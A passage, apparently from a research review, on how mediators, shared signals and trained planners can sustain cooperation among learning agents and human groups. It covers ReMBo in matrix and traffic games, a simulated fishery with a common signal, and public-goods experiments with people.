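The first two tests were repeated games for two agents. In Chicken, each agent is either risk-averse or risk-taking, and the first agent's payoff comes first:

| First agent, second agent | Both risk-averse | First risk-averse, second risk-taking | Both risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, yield | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Yield, dare | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Dare, yield | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
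| Dare, dare | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Guresti and colleagues write that the game becomes classic Chicken when both agents are risk-taking, but under their payoffs this happens when both are risk-averse. Chicken usually counts as a social dilemma, though these payoffs make it a weak one. Two risk-averse agents earn a total of 4 whether one or both yield, so the group loses nothing when one exploits the other. Two risk-taking agents each prefer to dare whatever the other does, but mutual yielding pays no more than mutual daring. They could do better by taking turns, averaging 1.5 each, but policies without memory can't alternate.

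The payoffs also mean that no ReMBo recommender can remove all temptation to lie or disobey in this game. Obeying is in every agent's interest only if the advice is a Nash equilibrium for each combination of types. If both agents are risk-averse, one must therefore yield and receive 1. If that agent claimed to be risk-taking, the recommender would tell the other to yield, and the liar would get 3. If the other agent turned out to be risk-taking, the liar would lose nothing, since it could still yield and get 1. If all four combinations of types are equally likely, the agent that would have had to yield gains 0.5 per round on average by lying.

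Stag Hunt is a coordination problem when both agents prefer stag, because neither gains by abandoning a joint hunt:

| First agent, second agent | Both prefer stag | First prefers stag, second rabbit | Both prefer rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, rabbit | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Rabbit, stag | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Rabbit, rabbit | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 3 |

With mixed preferences, hunting stag together gives the highest total, 5, but the agent that prefers rabbit gets only 2 and could get 3 by ignoring advice to hunt stag. The advice that both will follow is to hunt rabbits, for a total of 4. The agents' interests conflict, but this is not a social dilemma, because the agent that prefers rabbit is better off without cooperation.

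Guresti and colleagues compared ReMBo with three cooperative methods, which train agents to maximise the group's total reward: MA-TD3, VDN and DQN with a team reward. They also built a version of ReMBo on each. In both matrix games, the cooperative methods reached somewhat higher welfare than ReMBo, probably because advice that agents have no reason to disobey cannot achieve the highest possible total. If all combinations of types are equally likely, such advice can reach an average total of at most 3.5 in Chicken and 5 in Stag Hunt, compared with 3.75 and 5.5 without that restriction. Agents consistently had less to gain from deviating under ReMBo. The difference was largest in Chicken, where the gain from lying and disobeying was several times larger under the cooperative methods.

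Chicken also shows that carrying out ReMBo's threat against outsiders can hurt the agent that does so. If one agent stays out, the advice that harms it most is for the other to dare, which limits the outsider to a payoff of 1. But a risk-taking outsider will dare too, and a risk-averse agent that carries out the threat then gets 0 when it could get 1 by yielding. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have no incentive to punish, but answer that the policies would exist as code that agents could not easily rewrite during play. This makes the advice more like delegation, because it relies on agents being unable to change course.

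### Traffic games with 10 to 30 agents

The larger tests were about congestion. In the lane-changing game, either 15 or 30 drivers enter in three groups and have two chances to change lanes. Each driver has one of two targets, earns 20 for reaching it, and loses reward for delay. The second lane causes three times as much delay as the first for the same traffic, and changing lanes also slows the drivers behind. Delay is divided by the number of drivers who enter together, so doubling the group size doesn't by itself increase congestion.

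The other two games have ten agents each. In one, all agents start at the same place and travel to one of three destinations. In the other, starting points and destinations vary and the routes cross. Some roads have a fixed cost of 1, and others have a cost equal to the fraction of agents using them.

Suppose ten drivers choose between one road of each kind, which is the simplest network with such costs and simpler than either of theirs. If all ten take the variable road, each has a cost of 1 and the total is 10. Splitting them five and five gives the lowest possible total, 7.5, but a driver told to take the fixed road could cut its cost from 1 to 0.6 by disobeying. The best split in which no driver gains by switching puts nine on the variable road and one on the fixed road, for a total of 9.1. Advice alone can therefore achieve at most 36% of the possible saving. As in Cleanup, the best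 outcome requires some agents to accept a worse role, and an adviser cannot make them stay in it.

The results for all five games were as follows:

| Game | Agents | Kind of problem | ReMBo's welfare against the cooperative methods | Gains from deviating under ReMBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2 | Weak social dilemma, or none, depending on types | Somewhat lower | Lower, by several times for lying and disobeying |
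| Stag Hunt | 2 | Coordination | Somewhat lower | Lower |
| Lane changing | 15 and 30 | Congestion | Usually higher, except with VDN | Lower, though plain VDN slowly became competitive |
| Three destinations | 10 | Congestion | Mixed, sometimes higher | Considerably lower |
| Crossing routes | 10 | Congestion | Mixed, sometimes higher | Considerably lower |

Guresti and colleagues plot the median welfare and deviation gains over five training runs as learning curves and give no table of final values. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much agents could still gain by deviating. The higher welfare in some traffic games is surprising, because an added penalty should not help a method find the highest total welfare. Guresti and colleagues conjecture that the search for profitable deviations improves exploration by adding unusual play to the shared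 store.

The measurements are also less direct in the larger games. In the matrix games, Guresti and colleagues calculated the exact gains from ignoring recommendations by checking every possibility. In the traffic games, they estimated the gains using the critics from the end of training. The recommender had learned to keep those estimates low, so the low estimates could partly reflect errors in the critics rather than a real reduction in the gains. Training a new selfish agent against the finished recommendations would distinguish between these explanations.

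### Agents that test the advice

ReMBo leaves open how an agent would come to trust its adviser. *Learning When to Take Advice* (Hines and Larson, 2012) proposes a statistical test for this purpose. The paper contains proofs and two worked examples, but no experiment with learning agents.

In this setting, a mediator announces a fixed probability distribution over joint moves. In each round it draws a joint move and privately tells each agent its part. An agent first checks whether obeying would be in its interest if everyone else obeyed. If so, it follows the advice for a trial period; if not, it plays a random strategy. At the end of the period, each agent still following the advice uses a chi-squared test to compare the observed moves with the announced distribution. A large mismatch suggests somebody has stopped obeying, and the agent returns to its original learning algorithm.

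The worked examples use a two-agent coordination game with two good outcomes, one with payoffs of 2 and 5 and the other with 5 and 2. The remaining outcomes have payoffs of 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. With an error rate of 10%, the trial lasts 2,100 rounds. In the first example, the advice is a correlated equilibrium, the assumed frequencies of play match it closely, and both agents keep following the advice. In the second, one agent would gain by disobeying and plays at random, and the other detects this easily.

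The first example also shows that advice can be safe to follow, which is all the test establishes, and still give the agents low payoffs. The announced distribution is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, in which the agents randomise independently. Each agent's expected payoff is 1.67, less than the 2 it would get in the worse of the two good outcomes.

Hines and Larson then let the agents repeat the trial indefinitely. The trials get longer, their error rates keep shrinking, and much longer periods of ordinary play separate them. They prove that play converges to the mediator's advice with probability one if that advice is a correlated equilibrium. If it is not, the agents' average payoffs are eventually no lower than their own learning algorithms would have produced. The proof assumes that all agents use the same procedure and schedule, and that they see every move.

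In a prisoner's dilemma, advice to cooperate would fail the agent's first check, so this procedure would reject it before the trial began. The mediator's distribution never changes, so it can't include a threat to punish defection later. Hines and Larson left games with changing states to future work. Their test would be hard to extend to Cleanup because it compares the frequencies of joint moves, and five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 possible joint moves in every state.

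### Why learners may stop listening

Hines and Larson's agents trust the mediator at first, but reinforcement learners have no such disposition. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a sender that learns to advise a receiver while the receiver learns whether to listen. Early in training, the sender's messages are mostly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them. The sender then has no incentive to make them informative, and neither agent can improve the outcome by changing its behavior alone.

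Lin and colleagues argue that exact recommendations make this worse, because an agent that receives one can only obey or ignore it. They propose that the sender share information about the state instead, and they penalise messages that the receiver would do better to interpret differently.

The first test was a hiring game in which one in three students is strong. A professor knows which students are strong and sends an employer one of two signals about each. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. Without the obedience penalty, ordinary policy-gradient learning ended with the employer ignoring the signals, the worst result for both sides. With the penalty, the employer acted on them. The comparison supports training the adviser with incentive constraints, but not the claim that richer messages work better,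 because the game had only two signals and two actions.

The constrained professor also learned the strategy that benefited it most. In theory, this means recommending every strong student and just under half of the weak ones, which earns the professor almost 2/3 per student and leaves the employer almost no gain from following the recommendations. Honest letters would give each of them 1/3. In Ivanov and colleagues' game with sacrifice, the constraints similarly protected an agent from loss but left it little of the benefit.

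The second test looks more like Harvest, because the receiver moves around a small grid of apples. The receiver wants green apples but cannot see them. The sender can see them but gains only when the receiver reaches a red one. Lin and colleagues found that the sender did best when its training accounted for how its messages changed the receiver's actions. But only one agent moves and the agents share no resource, so there is no free-riding to prevent. The receiver listens because the sender has useful information, whereas an agent in Cleanup may already see that the river needs cleaning and still leave it to others.

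### Doubt about whether others will obey

ReMBo and Hines and Larson's first check both test whether an agent should obey if everyone else does. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement, called sequential obedience. It places the agents in an order and requires that each find its advice worth following even if it expects only those before it to obey. Advice can pass the first test but fail this one, as in ReMBo's Stag Hunt. When both agents prefer stag, neither gains by disobeying advice to hunt it if the other obeys. But an agent that obeys gets 3 if its partner also obeys and 0 if not, while hunting rabbit gets it 1 either way, so it should obey only if it believes its partner will obey with a probability of at least one third.

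Payments can overcome such doubts. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) pay each agent a small bonus when everyone obeys and a much larger sum when that agent obeys but another doesn't. In their Stag Hunt experiment, averaged over 20 runs, agents began to obey after the first few updates, well before the mediator had learned which advice was best. The large payments then stopped because they were no longer needed.

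Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the average payment shrinks towards zero as play continues, but the decline can be slow. Over T rounds, the bonus in their main algorithm is T^(−1/8) per round, which is still 0.1 when T is 100 million, in games where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Their method also steers agents only towards advice that would be an equilibrium without payments, so it could not sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with vanishing payments, because the gain from defecting does not shrink.

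### No test in Harvest or Cleanup

No published experiment appears to test whether learning agents in Harvest or Cleanup keep following the actions or policies a mediator recommends. *CoopEval* compares ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, but it excludes correlated recommendations from its definition of a cooperation mechanism.

The closest work linking correlated equilibrium to the formal setting of sequential social dilemmas is theoretical. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, models a norm as a rule for responding to a signal, together with a belief about how others respond. He applies this to Chicken, where yielding to an agent that dares earns 1 and a collision earns 0. L is the extra reward for daring rather than yielding against an agent that yields. If the two agents are never both told to dare, they can both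 be told to yield at most 1/(1 + 2L) of the time before an agent gains by disobeying. For L = 1 the limit is one third, the proportion in the private lottery described earlier; for L = 1.5 it falls to one quarter. Puelma Touzel assumes that agents' actions don't affect the next state, which excludes the depletion of apples in Harvest and the build-up of waste in Cleanup.

Jaques and colleagues trained agents to exchange messages in Cleanup and Harvest, but the messages came from other players and had no fixed meaning as advice. Lin and colleagues quote the Jaques group's observation that "Listeners selectively listen to a speaker only when it is beneficial."

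ReMBo could in principle do more in these gridworlds than in repeated matrix games, because a gridworld's state retains some evidence of past behaviour. Waste in the river shows that somebody has neglected to clean it, and an agent's position may show who. A recommended policy could tell the others to fine an agent that leaves the river while the waste is high. But ReMBo assumes that every agent knows the full state, while agents in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup see only part of the map. Agents in the apple field may not see that the cleaner has left, and fining it would reduce their own reward.

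## A shared signal in a simulated fishery

A signal can help agents coordinate even if it contains no advice. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) had groups of 2 to 64 independent learners fish a simulated stock, and let every agent see a number that cycled like the days of the week. The number followed a fixed pattern unrelated to the fish, so the agents learned only how to respond to it. With the signal, fish stocks survived in scarcer conditions and some groups earned many times more. The paper reports no test of whether a selfish agent could exploit the others, and its equations suggest that one could have done so in the most successful group.

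### The fishery

At each step, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If the stock is s, the agents' total effort is E, and an unfished stock settles at S, the total catch is

s × E / 2S,

or the whole stock if that is smaller. The agents divide the catch in proportion to their efforts. The remaining stock x then grows to x × e^(1 − x/S), so a nearly empty fishery multiplies about 2.7 times per step and a full one doesn't grow. Each unit of fish earns 1, and fishing costs nothing. An episode lasts 500 steps unless the fish run out first.

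An agent that fishes harder keeps the extra catch, while the whole group bears the loss of future stock. If only the present step counted, each agent would do best to fish at full effort, whatever the others did.

Danassis and colleagues set S in proportion to the number of agents and varied scarcity with a multiplier, M. At M = 1, full effort by everyone removes 63% of the stock per step, the most that regrowth can replace. Above 1, the stock can't collapse, and below about 0.63, one step of full effort empties the fishery. A group fishing at a steady rate must therefore keep its average effort below M.

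The paper's equations imply a highest possible catch, though the paper doesn't calculate it. The group reaches it by taking 43% of the stock at each step, which yields about 0.33S per step, or 131 × M per agent over an episode. The agents can do this without any signal if each fishes at a constant effort of about 0.68 × M.

### What the agents can see

Each agent observes only its own previous effort and reward, plus the signal if there is one. Danassis and colleagues argue that agents with so little information can't rule out everyone fishing heavily at once, because nothing coordinates their choices. Random exploration adds to the risk, since one bad step can destroy the stock, and the risk grows with the number of agents.

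An agent that has just fished still has enough information to work out how large the stock was, because its reward divided by its effort equals s/2S as long as the fish don't run out. An agent that rested has no catch from which to judge the stock. Even an agent that fished can't tell who caused a decline, and its only way to retaliate is to fish harder, which hurts everyone.

*Kant-Q* (2026) provides a contrast using a version of GovSim, a simulated fishery that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test language-model agents. Every learner sees the stock, which doubles after each month's catch, up to a limit of 20 tons per agent. Under the proposed algorithm, the lake survived all 12 months and each agent caught 120 tons, without taking turns or using a signal. But the algorithm learns a single action for all agents, so none can take more than another. The experiment therefore removes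 both the temptation to overfish and the uncertainty about the stock, and it can't show how much good observation helps selfish agents. A direct test would repeat Danassis and colleagues' experiment with the stock visible to the agents and nothing else changed.

### Results for 2 to 64 agents

The signal usually had as many values as there were agents. It moved to the next value at each step and started at a random point in each episode. The agents learned with PPO, the algorithm that McAleer and colleagues used in Cleanup, and had a discount factor of 0.99. The table gives total reward per episode, averaged over eight training runs, first without the signal and then with it:

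| M | 2 agents | 8 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.7 / 43.5 | 4.7 / 160.1 | 10.7 / 10.7 | 20.5 / 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 122.3 / 111.6 | 141.9 / 193.5 | 12.8 / 39.4 | 25.7 / 25.8 |
| 0.7 | 172.7 / 179.3 | 121.3 / 211.7 | 34.1 / 196.6 | 41.5 / 52.6 |
| 0.9 | 197.5 / 207.2 | 327.9 / 395.1 | 165.8 / 637.3 | 101.1 / 1,517.3 |
| 1.0 | 223.3 / 229.0 | 482.3 / 524.6 | 592.3 / 1,718.0 | 297.3 / 5,350.5 |
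| 1.2 | 280.6 / 278.6 | 1,046.4 / 1,051.1 | 4,180.3 / 4,784.5 | 8,367.9 / 9,900.7 |

Danassis and colleagues report that the signal raised welfare by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. The largest increase came with eight agents at M = 0.4. With the signal, their stock lasted 491 steps, compared with an average of 11 without it, but their reward of 160 was still only 38% of the possible maximum. These percentages are very large because the comparison group earned almost nothing, so the average is a poor guide to a typical fishery.

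Without the signal, groups of 32 and 64 agents kept the stock alive for all 500 steps only at M = 1 and above, where episodes would have run to the end even if every agent had fished at full effort. With the signal, groups of 32 succeeded from M = 0.7 and groups of 64 from M = 0.9. Across all group sizes, Danassis and colleagues report that the range of survivable conditions was 17% to 300% larger with the signal, and 46% larger on average.

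The signal also reduced training time at M = 1 and below, by 13% on average and by up to 53%. In richer fisheries, where the agents could not destroy the stock, training took 14% longer with the signal.

In some settings the signal did not help. Two agents earned 9% less with it at M = 0.5 and 5% less at M = 0.6, differences unlikely to be due to chance. Sixty-four agents exhausted the stock at every level of M from 0.2 to 0.8, with or without the signal. Danassis and colleagues also tried another learning algorithm, DDPG, but it never produced a sustainable policy. They suspect that PPO succeeded because its limit on each update prevents sudden catastrophic changes.

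The signal raised welfare even when its number of values differed from the number of agents. In groups of 32 with M between 0.7 and 0.9, a signal with 16 values raised welfare by 263% on average, and one with 48 values raised it by 474%. Signals with 23 and 41 values, which don't divide evenly among 32 agents, raised it by 255% and 416%. Agents could therefore use any available clock or calendar without knowing the size of their group.

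### How turn-taking helps

The agents used the signal to take turns. In one example with four agents and four signal values, the first and third agents fished on values 1 and 3, and the other two on values 2 and 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with an average effort of about 40%. In another example, two agents with a three-value signal alternated on the first two values and both rested on the third.

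The larger groups followed a similar pattern. Danassis and colleagues classed effort below 0.33 as idle and effort of 0.66 or more as active, then compared behaviour in the scarcest conditions in which each group avoided depletion. In groups of eight, 61% of agents were idle and 30% were active at a given step with the signal, whereas 84% were between the two thresholds without it. In groups of 32 without the signal, every agent was active. The signal affected behaviour most in the scarcest fisheries that survived, and less as fish became more plentiful.

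*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) explains that agents can use a common signal, a random number they all see, to arrange for exactly one of them to act. Agents that choose at random and independently cannot do this reliably, however well they have been trained.

But a fishery doesn't need this kind of coordination, since constant moderate effort by everyone produces the highest catch. Turn-taking alone may not save the stock. With four agents at M = 0.5, two fishing at full effort while two rest would bring average effort to exactly M, the point at which regrowth can no longer keep up. The agents in the example must also have fished at less than full effort on their turns.

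Danassis and colleagues present resting periods as close to the best possible strategy, citing a proof that the best total effort always switches between zero and the maximum. This result can't hold in scarce fisheries. At M = 0.5, one step of maximum effort removes every fish, so a group that used only those two levels could catch at most S in an episode. Steady fishing would yield about 165 times as much. The proof omits the case in which a slight change in effort doesn't affect the total catch, which is the case at the best steady catch.

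The signal must therefore help by making a good pattern easier to learn. Danassis and colleagues point out that when everyone fishes at every step, each agent's reward depends on many others that are still changing their behaviour. If most agents rest at any one time, fewer of them affect the catch. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

### Fairness from a meaningless signal

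The idea comes from earlier work on agents that must avoid choosing the same option. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2013) considers N wireless devices that share C channels. A device gains by transmitting alone on a channel, but if two transmit on it together, both fail and incur a penalty. In the efficient Nash equilibria, each channel is always used by the same single device, and the remaining devices never transmit.

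Cigler and Faltings let the devices see what they call a "stupid" signal, such as a clock or the decimal part of a stock price. Each device keeps a table that assigns either a channel or silence to each signal value. After a collision, a device gives up its claim for that value with a fixed probability. When a device is quiet, it checks a random channel and claims that channel for the current value if it is free. Cigler and Faltings prove that the devices eventually fill every channel without collisions for every signal value, and that the expected time grows only polynomially with the numbers of channels and signal values. The devices thus reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator telling them what to do.

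Each signal value is in effect a separate lottery for the channels, so more values give a device more chances to win. Cigler and Faltings measure fairness by the Jain index, which equals 1 when all shares are equal. With K signal values it is

CK / (CK + N − C).

For 64 devices and one channel, the index is 0.02 with one signal value and 0.50 with 64. It exceeds 0.9 only with more than 567 values. Other researchers applied the method to a real wireless network, using the transmitted data as the signal. Cigler and Faltings report that this network's throughput was two to three times that of random access.

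Agents in the fishery can divide a catch, whereas only one device at a time can use a channel. The signal raised the total catch but had little effect on how equally the agents shared it, as the Jain index was above 0.97 both with and without the signal.

### The stubborn agent

Cigler and Faltings acknowledge that their method relies on agents being willing to cooperate. If using a channel costs nothing, a selfish agent can keep transmitting until all the others give up. The others then gain nothing by returning, because they would only cause a collision. The final arrangement can therefore be an equilibrium even though following the procedure that led to it was not in every agent's interest. They propose charging agents to use a channel, so that a rational agent is indifferent between using it and yielding.

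In the follow-up, *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate*, Danassis and Faltings (2018) say that cooperating with the earlier algorithm "is not rational" for a selfish agent. They add authorities that record each successful use, allow each agent one turn per cycle of the signal, and punish anyone who takes more. The punishment might be to ignore the offender's transmissions or to deny access to everyone. They prove that, under these rules, following the convention is approximately a best response after any history of play. But the rules require an institution that can monitor and punish agents, which is a much stronger requirement than a common clock.

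The 2021 fishery has no quotas or punishments, and the cost of fishing is zero. Suppose eight agents at M = 0.5 share the best steady catch, and one switches permanently to full effort while the others keep theirs unchanged. Under the paper's equations, the stock survives at a lower level. In the long run, the overfisher's catch rises by 90%, and each of the others catches 35% less.

### Would a selfish agent keep to the pattern?

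When selfish agents all see the same signal, they have to play a Nash equilibrium for each of its values, which limits what the signal can achieve. In the version of Chicken in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the total payoff therefore can't exceed 9.33. The paper says a shared random seed reaches 10.5, the total in the best correlated equilibrium, but reaching that total requires private advice, as in the earlier example of Chicken.

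In a single step of the fishery, full effort by everyone is the only equilibrium, whatever the signal's value. A selfish agent therefore has reason to fish less only if doing so affects later steps. It may hold back to protect its own later catches, or because it expects others to fish harder if the stock falls.

The first reason can be calculated by assuming that each agent fishes at a constant rate, has a discount factor of 0.99, and expects the others not to react to what it does. The table below compares the equilibrium under these assumptions with the measured results, all as shares of the maximum catch. The percentages are not from the paper.

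| Agents | M | Measured without signal | Measured with signal | Selfish equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 27% | 37% | 57% |
| 64 | 0.9 | 1% | 20% | 8% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 4% | 64% | 8% |
| 64 | 1.2 | 83% | 99% | 85% |

The groups of eight did worse than purely selfish agents could have done. The signal may only have helped them act in their own interest, so their improvement is not evidence that they resisted a temptation to free-ride.

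The groups of 64 did better than the selfish equilibrium. At M = 1.2, reaching 99% of the maximum required an average effort of roughly 82%. One agent that switched to full effort would have earned about a fifth more. The stock would have fallen by about 0.3%, which the other 63 would hardly have noticed among ordinary variations in their catch, so they could not have deterred the switch by threatening to respond. The agents therefore appear to have learned together a pattern that any one of them could have exploited.

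The training procedure may explain why they had not yet done so. Danassis and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 episodes but stopped early once 200 consecutive episodes had each lasted at least 475 steps, with total reward varying by no more than 5%. Above M = 1 the stock always survives, so only the reward condition mattered. At M = 1.2, training in the 64-agent groups with the signal ended after 816 episodes on average, and a slow drift towards full effort could have begun undetected.

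The signal might have delayed selfish behaviour instead of supporting cooperation. Each of its 64 values appears only once every 64 steps, so an agent has less experience from which to learn its best response to each. Giving each agent a private cycle of the same length, unrelated to the others', would help to test this. If welfare stayed high, coordination through a common signal could not be the reason.

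Danassis and colleagues report no test with a deviating agent, and no later work appears to have run one in this fishery. For the 64-agent group at M = 1.2, the calculation above predicts that a new selfish agent, trained among the others while their policies are frozen, would learn to fish at full effort whatever the signal's value.

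## Human groups advised by a trained planner

The mediators and signals described so far acted on software agents. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a trained adviser on people. Groups of 16 played a public goods game for money while a neural network, called a social planner, suggested who should interact with whom. Players could reject any suggestion. In the last round, 77.7% of players cooperated, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed. But defectors still earned at least as much on average as cooperators, so agents that learn only from their own reward might respond differently.

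### A public goods game on a network

Each player is linked to some of the others and in each round chooses either to cooperate with all of these neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating costs the player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. A player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate, therefore earns 0.10m − 0.05k by cooperating and 0.10m by defecting. If all 16 players are linked to one another and cooperate, each earns 0.75 per round. If one of them defects instead, that player earns 1.50.

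In every round, the planner observes all the links and everyone's latest choice, then suggests links to create or break. It never advises players on whether to cooperate, so a player can accept all of its suggestions and still defect.

The value of a link in a single round depends on both players' choices:

| | Link to a cooperator | Link to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to a cooperator** | 0.05 | −0.05 |
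| **Value to a defector** | 0.10 | 0 |

Cooperators can therefore easily accept advice to link to each other, but a cooperator who follows advice to link to a defector takes a risk. In the next round alone, the cooperator can expect to gain only if the defector is more than 50% likely to start cooperating.

The game lasted 15 rounds, but McKee and colleagues didn't tell participants this, so nobody could plan to defect in the last one. Participants first had to pass a test on the rules, and about a quarter failed. On average, participants spent 26.5 minutes on the study and earned $11.79.

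### Training on simulated players

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so McKee and colleagues trained the planner on bots. After the first round, a bot cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₀ + β₁ × neighbours + β₂ × cooperating neighbours + β₃ × share of neighbours cooperating + θ.

Bots accepted suggestions with one of four fixed probabilities (β), depending on whether the planner suggested making or breaking the link and whether the other player had just cooperated. All bots shared these probabilities but differed in their general inclination to cooperate (θ). McKee and colleagues fitted the β and θ values to the behaviour of people in the experiment's comparison groups.

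The planner was a graph neural network, which processes information about players and the links between them. Like Ivanov and colleagues' mediator, it learned by an actor-critic method. Its reward combined the players' earnings with a measure of the quality of its recommendations. McKee and colleagues trained 30 copies from different random starting points, each for up to 50 million rounds. The copies learned similar policies, and one of the best then advised people without further training.

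The bots imitated people but didn't learn, so a bot wouldn't switch to defecting every time even if that would have earned it more. The planner therefore learned to influence players with fixed habits and didn't have to satisfy an incentive constraint.

### Cooperation with and without the planner

McKee and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives. In one, the links never changed. In another, the adviser picked 30% of all possible links at random each round and suggested reversing them. In the third, the adviser followed a clustering rule that separated defectors from cooperators and then linked cooperators to each other. It also suggested a few random changes.

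Across these four conditions, an average of 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. The table also includes three follow-up experiments, for which the main text gives only the trend. A negative trend means that cooperation fell over the game.

| Adviser | Groups | Participants | Cooperation in the last round | Estimated trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed links) | 11 | 176 | 42.8% | −0.24 |
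| Random suggestions | 13 | 208 | 57.0% | −0.13 |
| Clustering rule | 11 | 176 | 61.2% | −0.07 |
| Trained planner | 13 | 208 | 77.7% | 0.04 |
| Simple rule based on the planner | 14 | 224 | – | 0.04 |
| Same number of links, ignoring players' choices | 12 | 192 | – | −0.17 |
| As many links as possible | 13 | 208 | – | −0.51 |

The planner's advantage over each of the three alternatives is statistically clear. Cooperation rose only slightly in the planner's groups, with a 95% confidence interval for the trend of 0.01 to 0.07. The planner mainly prevented the decline that occurred under the alternatives.

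The main text gives no acceptance rates, which would be the most direct measure of whether people follow the advice, but the network provides some indirect evidence. The planner considered all 120 pairs of players in each round. According to the counts that McKee and colleagues report, a link already existed when the planner considered the pair in 87% of cases where both players had just cooperated, 67% where one had cooperated and one had defected, and 39% where both had defected. The planner's advice would produce this order, so people probably accepted much of it. The percentages also reflect the starting network and players who changed their behaviour, so they can't be converted into an acceptance rate.

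Players could refuse every suggestion, but they couldn't switch to a group without a planner. The experiment therefore shows that voluntary advice can work, but not that people would choose to receive it. McKee and colleagues propose an exit option for future work.

### Small neighbourhoods for defectors

The planner nearly always suggested linking two cooperators and always suggested breaking a link between two defectors. For a cooperator and a defector, it suggested a link 58% of the time when they were not linked and a break 50% of the time when they were. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

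The resulting network had a dense core in which 96.7% of players were cooperators and a periphery in which 61.2% were defectors. A typical defector had few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) helps explain why this might work. In a very similar game with the same costs and benefits, people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had many neighbours. Cooperation also costs less in a small neighbourhood, at 0.10 per round with two neighbours compared with 0.75 with fifteen. A defector should therefore be more likely to start cooperating in a small group of cooperators. McKee and colleagues' bots responded to the same features of their neighbourhoods, so the planner could learn this in simulation.

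McKee and colleagues tested whether the planner's visible strategy explained its success by writing a simple rule that used only the players' latest choices and the round number. The rule suggested breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. It sustained cooperation about as well as the neural network. The two follow-ups that ignored players' choices failed to sustain cooperation, so the number of links doesn't explain the planner's success.

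But conciliation may not be necessary. Shirado and Christakis had bots offer people changes to their links over 30 rounds, with eight groups in each condition. When the bots offered only to cut links to defectors, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. When they offered only new links to cooperators, it fell from 69.9% to 31.7%. The second policy, which seems generous to defectors, did not limit how many cooperators a defector could exploit. By contrast, McKee and colleagues' planner kept defectors' neighbourhoods small and became stricter over time.

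It is harder to explain why separating defectors raised cooperation in the 2020 experiment, while cooperation fell under the clustering rule in 2023. The 2020 games lasted twice as long, and each person began with a link to a bot that always cooperated. The clustering rule suggested new links between cooperators, whereas the 2020 bots offered only to cut links to defectors. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and the two experiments can't establish which treatment of defectors is best in general.

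### An allocation that players cannot refuse

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a trained planner more power. Four people depend on a common pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, the planner decides how much to give each player, and the players decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, and players keep whatever they don't return as earnings. Players can't reject an allocation or take more than the planner gives them, and a player who receives nothing has no decision to make.

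Koster and colleagues compared the planner with fixed rules. Under an equal split, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but receives only a quarter of that, 0.35, in the next round. This is a social dilemma, and only 5% of groups kept the pool going for all 40 rounds. The other main rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player last returned. As long as the pool is below its maximum, each player gets back 1.4 times what they returned. In effect, this rule replaces the commons with four private accounts and removes the gain from free-riding. But a player who returns nothing once is excluded for good. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but none ended with all four players still active.

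The trained planner produced a surplus about 150% higher than the proportional rule did and divided it more equally. It kept 65% of games going to the end, and all four players remained active in 55% of those games. It typically excluded defectors for one to five rounds, then made them a more generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full.

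If we make the simplifying assumption that the other players' behaviour and the pool stay unchanged, temporary exclusion has to last at least three rounds to deter a selfish player. Suppose each player receives 50 units per round from a full pool, which the group can sustain if everyone keeps 14.3 and returns 35.7. A player who keeps all 50 and then gets nothing for two rounds earns 50 over three rounds, compared with 42.9 from cooperating. With a three-round exclusion, the defector earns 50 over four rounds, compared with 57.1 from cooperating. The planner's exclusions range from one to five rounds, so some are too short to deter a player who studies the pattern.

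Koster and colleagues also turned the planner's strategy into a simple rule. When the pool has size R, it gives weight (R/200)²² to an equal split and the remaining weight to the proportional rule. The equal split receives about 10% of the weight when the pool is 90% full and all of it when the pool is full. In a comparison with 40 groups per condition, the rule and the trained planner produced similar surpluses. A retrained planner later produced a somewhat larger surplus than the rule, but players said the rule was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play with it again.

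Part of this preference may come from the instructions. Koster and colleagues explained how the simple rule worked but told players only that the trained planner aimed to maximise everyone's earnings. Even so, in a voluntary scheme where players could choose their allocator, the one that produced the highest surplus might not attract the most players.

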